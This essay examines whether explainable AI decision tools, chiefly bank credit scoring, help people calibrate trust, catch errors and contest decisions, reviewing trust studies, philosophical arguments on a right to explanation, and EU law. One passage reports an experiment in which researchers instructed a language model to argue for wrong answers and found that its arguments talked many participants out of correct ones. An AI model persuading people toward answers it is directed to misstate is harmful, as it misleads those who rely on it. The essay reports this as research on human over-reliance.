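Suppose the bank tells its officers that the tool sometimes mistakes weekly wages for monthly ones. An officer could use this to check applicants who are paid weekly and accept the tool's other answers with more confidence. Or she could trust the tool more just because its mistakes now make sense to her, and check nothing. The students' trust rose even when it was unwarranted, which suggests that some of them reacted in the second way.

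In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it, even slightly. An officer can adjust an opaque forecast as easily as an inspectable one, so a bank might gain her cooperation by letting her adjust the forecast without explaining it.

More explanation does not always increase trust. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) reports a field experiment in which students graded one another's work and an algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh or lenient graders. One group saw only their final grade, a second also read how the adjustment worked, and a third saw all of this plus their peers' original grades and how the algorithm had changed them.

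Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally in all three groups. Those who got a lower grade than expected trusted it less if they saw only the grade, but an explanation of the method prevented this loss. Also showing them the original grades lowered trust again.

Kizilcec measured trust by asking students how well they understood the process and how fair and accurate they thought it was. The study did not test whether they could identify wrong grades, so its results don't show that designers should offer a moderate amount of information. A student who saw that three classmates had given her very different grades might have had good reason to trust the result less, in which case the extra information was useful even though it lowered her trust.

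### More trust and better-matched trust

A tool can gain trust without its users becoming any better at deciding when to trust it. Suppose the bank's tool is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and an officer accepts three-quarters of its answers whether they are right or wrong. Compare what happens if an explanation reassures her with what happens if it helps her recognise errors:

| | Right answers accepted, out of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | All answers accepted | Right decisions |
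|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 | 15 | 75 | 65 |
| Reassured | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
| Better at recognising errors | 60 | 5 | 65 | 75 |

The reassured officer gets more decisions right than before only because the tool is usually right. If the tool were usually wrong, the same reassurance would make her decisions worse. The officer who recognises errors gets the most decisions right, even though she accepts fewer of the tool's answers than she did at first, which a survey might record as a fall in trust.

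A person's trust in a tool can match its overall accuracy without helping her pick out its mistakes. What people say about their trust may also not match what they do. Lee points out in *Trust in automation* that trust guides people's reliance on a machine but does not completely determine it.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's trust comes to match an assistant's accuracy. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answers to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. Some experiments added a group for whom it was right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some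 participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did.

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about. In the third, it was the one she had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model always argued for a wrong answer.

| Experiment | Did participants learn the correct answers? | Accepted the model's fifth answer after four right ones | Accepted it after four wrong ones |
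|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the correct answers relied much less on a model that had been wrong. Those who did not learn them relied on the model about as much whatever its record (the difference between 38 and 48 per cent was not statistically significant). Participants in the second experiment estimated that the always-wrong model made incorrect statements more often than the always-right one, but they followed it just as readily.

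A loan officer who uses an AI tool finds out whether its judgements were right only years later, if at all. For her trust to match the tool's accuracy, someone else has to collect the results and tell her.

A model with a good record can still mislead people in a particular case. In the third experiment, two-thirds of the people whose model had been right four times gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one, although participants had been 95 per cent confident in the correct answer on average. Trusting the model was reasonable, given its record.

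To avoid the mistake, participants would have had to judge the model's argument. To test whether arguments helped, the third experiment also gave some participants only a one-line hint with the model's answer. The arguments made people easier to mislead on the fifth question, where 42 per cent of those who heard them gave up their correct answer, compared with 17 per cent of those who saw only the hint.

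But the arguments also helped people to tell right advice from wrong. Among participants who did not learn the correct answers, the model persuaded people in 81 per cent of early disagreements when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. For bare hints, the figures were 25 and 32 per cent. This comparison was exploratory, and each model was either right in all four early conversations or wrong in all four, so its earlier arguments may have affected the later conversations. In the first two experiments, right answers had no such advantage on the final question, which participants knew little about. Perhaps an argument helps people catch an error only if they already know enough to check it.

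A fourth experiment compared language models with human advisers. On the last question, a model that had always been right persuaded 90 per cent of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55 per cent. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, which did not differ significantly. This resembles the finding of Dietvorst and colleagues that people punish a machine's errors more than a person's. But the researchers did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, and about half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. The models' messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers', so people may have been responding to something other than whether the adviser was a machine.

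### Is a preference for inspectable tools evidence of their value?

Some surveys ask people what they prefer without asking them to give anything up for it. Van der Veer and colleagues mention one in which 88 per cent of 170 doctors preferred explainable AI, but nobody asked them to accept lower accuracy in return. The juries are better evidence because jurors had to weigh explainability against accuracy when they voted.

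Even a carefully considered vote can rest on a mistaken prediction. The jurors who wanted explanations so that people could find and correct bias assumed that people would do so. Experiments are a better guide than votes to whether people do, and most experiments on catching errors are discouraging. People can also prefer a format that serves them badly, like the students who slightly favoured reasoning traces that began with a plan but often blamed the wrong step when using them.

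People may not want inspectable tools mainly so that they can repair them. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should reason more as humans do, reports a survey about self-driving cars and kidney allocation. Most participants considered accuracy essential, and more than half thought it essential or very desirable that the AI decide much as they would if they had enough time and information. Among equally accurate systems, participants ranked an AI that reasoned like a human and was easy to understand, but that nobody could modify, above one that was easy to understand and modify but reasoned like a machine.

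Familiar reasoning may be easier to check, which would be a good reason to prefer it. It may also just feel more trustworthy, in which case it could have the same effect as the explanations Dzindolet and colleagues gave students.

A preference is much better evidence when people want the explanation for their own use. If a rejected applicant wants to know what to change before she applies again, she is the best judge of whether that matters to her. It is still a factual question whether a particular explanation tells her what to change, and an unfaithful one could lead her to spend a year paying off debts that didn't affect the decision.

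## What is transparency for if a tool is already accurate?

A rejected applicant can use an explanation to learn what to change, even if the bank's tool is almost never wrong. Philosophers have made three arguments for transparency, including this one, that would still matter if nobody could improve the tool's accuracy. One is about the professionals who use a tool, and the other two are about the people it judges.

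### Learning from a tool's reasons

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu argue in *Critical Engagement* (2025) that doctors can learn from a transparent tool much as they learn from a colleague. They imagine a doctor who plans one treatment and then consults a tool that recommends another. She sees that the recommendation depended partly on the patient's ethnicity, investigates, and discovers a genetic risk she had overlooked. She changes the treatment and knows about the risk from then on. If she had followed the same recommendation from an opaque tool, this patient would have done equally well, but the doctor would not have learned about the risk.

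Their argument has four steps:

1. A transparent tool shows a professional why it made a recommendation.
2. By assessing those reasons, she can learn facts or connections that she had missed.
3. This makes her better at her job, which benefits her patients.
4. So hospitals have a reason to prefer transparent tools, although greater accuracy or speed may outweigh it.

The value of what professionals learn from an inspectable tool depends on how much work they still do without it. Suppose a bank chooses an inspectable tool that is four percentage points less accurate than the alternative, and so makes 40 fewer right decisions per thousand. If the bank's officers learn enough from the tool to raise their own accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent, they make up the loss only if they decide about a thousand applications without the tool for every thousand decided with it.

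The main difficulty is that a doctor may learn nothing, or something false, from the reasons behind a tool's accurate predictions. Lim and colleagues discuss an imaginary patient for whom a tool recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy, partly because he likes badminton. They suggest that his doctor could treat badminton as a sign of an active life and ask him how he wants to live. The conversation might be useful, but she would be guessing what the badminton means. The pneumonia models were also accurate, but a doctor who learned from them that asthma protects patients would have become worse at treating them.

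Researchers have more time to sort good lessons from bad ones. Lim and colleagues mention an AI model that linked the outcomes of some cardiac arrest patients to their creatinine, which doctors measure to check the kidneys. This led to a new score that includes creatinine, for deciding which patients should receive a particular form of life support. The example shows that people can get new hypotheses from a model, but not that reading its explanations makes doctors on a ward better at diagnosis.

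Professionals may also stop engaging with a tool once it is good enough. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes a study in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Recruiters whose system was right 85 per cent of the time did worse, and spent less time on the task, than those whose system was right 75 per cent of the time. People who spend little time on the candidates are unlikely to study the system's reasons.

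### What a fair procedure requires

If a court convicts someone without hearing her, she has a complaint even if she is guilty. The philosophers Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie hold that a fair procedure must let people speak and present evidence, even when the court could reach the right result without hearing them. A person can't answer the case against her unless she knows what it is, so anyone who uses AI tools in the procedure owes her reasons, however accurate the tools are.

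Buijsman brings together several arguments of this kind. One, from Seth Lazar, concerns the power that AI systems give some people over others. Lazar argues that good results do not make this power legitimate, even if those who hold it use it for the common good. Buijsman's own new argument is instead that opaque tools often lead to worse decisions once people have to work with them.

A bank could reply that it owes applicants its reasons for using the tool, not the reasons behind each of the tool's answers. It could publish the tool's purpose, its error rates for different groups and how to appeal. Buijsman accepts that this would help people object to the tool as a whole, but it would not help them much to contest a particular decision. Knowing that the tool is right 92 per cent of the time would not help the applicant with the swapped digits show that it was wrong about her.

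He concludes that people must be able to explain the decision, but they don't always need to explain the tool to do so. At one health insurer, an AI system scores each claim, and the company automatically pays those that score highly enough. An employee assesses the rest without AI, so every rejected claimant can ask a person for reasons. Another system suggests which tests to run when sepsis is suspected, and doctors use the results to diagnose the patient.

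The bank could copy the insurer by letting its opaque tool approve the safest applications and leaving the others to its officers. This seems the most practical way to meet the demand for fairness, but the officers would then decide the harder cases without a tool that may be better at them. They might also realise that the tool had approved none of the applications they receive, and become stricter without being able to say why.

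### Planning and contesting

In 2009, the city of Washington introduced a model to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses the case to introduce what she calls informed self-advocacy. This is a set of abilities: to have a say in an institution's rules, to adjust one's behaviour to them, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. Her argument is roughly this:

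1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they can't avoid an institution that has power over them or controls something they need.
2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to them.

People can sometimes challenge a decision with only a little evidence, which might cast doubt on the third step. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down after a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father complained to the US agency that handles workplace discrimination. But his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position would not know anything was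 wrong unless the employer had to say why it thought the test was relevant.

The fourth step poses a dilemma because a simple explanation may leave out what mattered, while a detailed one may be too expensive to produce and too hard to understand. Vredenburgh answers that decision-makers should describe their rules in general terms and that people should have free access to experts, like the caseworkers who help people claim benefits. She thinks general rules are often enough. Once the method behind Robodebt was public, for example, people could dispute their debts without a detailed account of how the department had calculated each one.

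General rules are less useful when they only approximate what a complex model does. Vredenburgh wants people to know what causes good outcomes, such as what helps borrowers repay, so that they can plan. But an applicant who follows this advice may become a safer borrower and still be refused if the tool's output depends mostly on her postcode. Vredenburgh accepts that the right to explanation may rule out opaque procedures altogether when the stakes are high and an institution is distributing harms or entitlements.

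Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases a right to an explanation is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from it. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, also doubts that anyone can extract the desired explanations from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a general right. Without explanations, though, we can't easily tell how rare these cases are.

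### Contesting a decision as a way of finding errors

The person a tool judges often knows things the tool's users don't. A loan applicant knows how much she earns, whether she has a second job and whether an old debt is hers. When she contests a refusal, she also checks the bank's data free of charge.

Suppose a bank's tool refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of those refusals are mistakes. If nobody gets reasons, perhaps a fifth of the refused applicants appeal, whether or not the refusal was right. The bank then receives 40 appeals, and 12 of them, or 30 per cent, concern real mistakes, the same share it would expect to find by checking refusals at random. Now suppose everyone gets reasons, and half of the wrongly refused applicants appeal but only a tenth of the others do. The bank receives 44 appeals, and 30 of them, or 68 per cent, concern real mistakes. Several appeals about weekly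 wages could then help the bank find a fault in the code.

Appeals only reveal mistakes that hurt the applicant. An applicant the tool wrongly approves has no reason to complain, so the bank has to find those errors another way. People also differ in how much time and confidence they have to appeal, so the bank might mostly learn about mistakes that affect its better-educated customers.

People can spot some errors without an explanation. If an opaque tool showed the income figure it had used alongside its refusal, the applicant would notice the swapped digits. Buijsman accepts that access to the data is enough for mistakes like this, but argues that people need an explanation to dispute the reasoning. An explanation can also show which of many entries affected the result, which Glenn Rodríguez could not find out about his COMPAS score.

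### What European law requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, a person subject to a fully automated decision can generally ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), an Austrian dispute over a €10 telephone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in February 2025 that she has "a genuine right to an explanation", because she cannot make full use of those rights without understanding the reasons for the decision. Her right of access must also let her check that the company's data about her are correct.

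The explanation the Court requires has to be faithful, which may be difficult for a company that doesn't know how its own tool works. The judgment also prevents EU countries from having a general rule, as Austria did, that denies access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, and the decision seriously affects someone in a way that she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, notes that she has this right even if a human was involved in the decision. A loan officer might satisfy Article 86 by giving her own reasons and saying how she used the tool's score, even if she can't explain the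 score.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. A week earlier, an amendment to the Act postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, including credit tools, until 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment left the Act's general starting date unchanged. A lender might still argue that Article 86 has no effect yet, because the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk.

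### When transparency does harm

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that disclosure alone doesn't lead people to trust those who deserve it and distrust those who don't. Publishing information reduces secrecy, but it doesn't stop people from deceiving others, and officials who know that the public will read everything they write may write evasively. Dun & Bradstreet disclosed a score to its customer, but the score gave her a false picture of how the company had rated her. O'Neill's argument is a good one against simply publishing more, but it doesn't count against giving people something they can check, which she also thinks they need to place their trust well.

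C. Thi Nguyen raises a more fundamental objection to transparency. He argues that experts often have reasons only other experts can follow. If they have to justify themselves to the public, they may invent reasons that sound acceptable, or begin to act only on reasons outsiders can understand. A loan officer who knows her region's farms might see that a farmer with poor figures is a safe borrower. If she has to defend every loan to head office with figures, she may stop making such loans. Nguyen accepts that transparency also exposes bias and corruption, and some reasons that outsiders can't follow are prejudices.

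An interpretable model has the same limitation by design, because it can use only patterns that a person can follow. A bank can measure how much accuracy this loses by comparing the model with an opaque one, but it is much harder to measure how much worse an expert's judgement has become because she has to explain it.

Nguyen also argues that a feeling of clarity can end inquiry too soon. People have limited time to think and tend to stop when something seems clear, so anyone who can produce that feeling can keep them from asking further questions. This is a problem for the argument about contesting. A wrongly refused applicant who receives a neat explanation may decide that the bank was right and never appeal, whereas a bare "refuse" might have made her angry enough to ask for her file.

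### Medical AI that nobody can explain

Da Silva's *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* defends using medical AI that nobody can explain, at least in lower-risk cases, provided it passes rigorous tests. It mainly responds to Jocelyn Maclure, who argues that organisations should have a legal duty to explain algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. Maclure thinks such decisions are legitimate only if the public can examine the reasons for them. He accepts that individual humans are often opaque too, but says that courts and other institutions make up for this by demanding reasons.

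Da Silva answers that medicine already has such institutions and that they can examine an opaque tool. Researchers test a new product in trials, regulators review its safety, and health systems decide whether it is worth paying for. These steps give the public reasons for using a product even if, as with lithium, nobody fully knows how it works. Doctors have to tell patients about a treatment's risks and benefits but not its mechanism. Da Silva thinks they should also tell them when an AI tool is opaque. He wants stronger evidence before release and regular outside audits afterwards.

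Da Silva imagines a tool that has performed well for years on many different groups of patients. A post-hoc explanation then suggests that it relies on some very odd inputs. He sees little reason to withdraw the tool, and would treat the result as a starting point for research. The asthma rule looked odd too, and using it could have killed people. But Da Silva also supposes that patients do better in the long run when doctors follow his tool's recommendations, which nobody had shown for the pneumonia models. Odd inputs are much less worrying if a trial has shown that following a tool helps patients.

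His argument is harder to apply to the bank. A doctor who follows a tool's advice can usually see whether her patient improves, and can change the treatment if he doesn't. A bank gets no such feedback about the applicants it refuses. A regulator's approval of the tool would not help the applicant with the swapped digits, because the regulator never saw the income figure the clerk typed.
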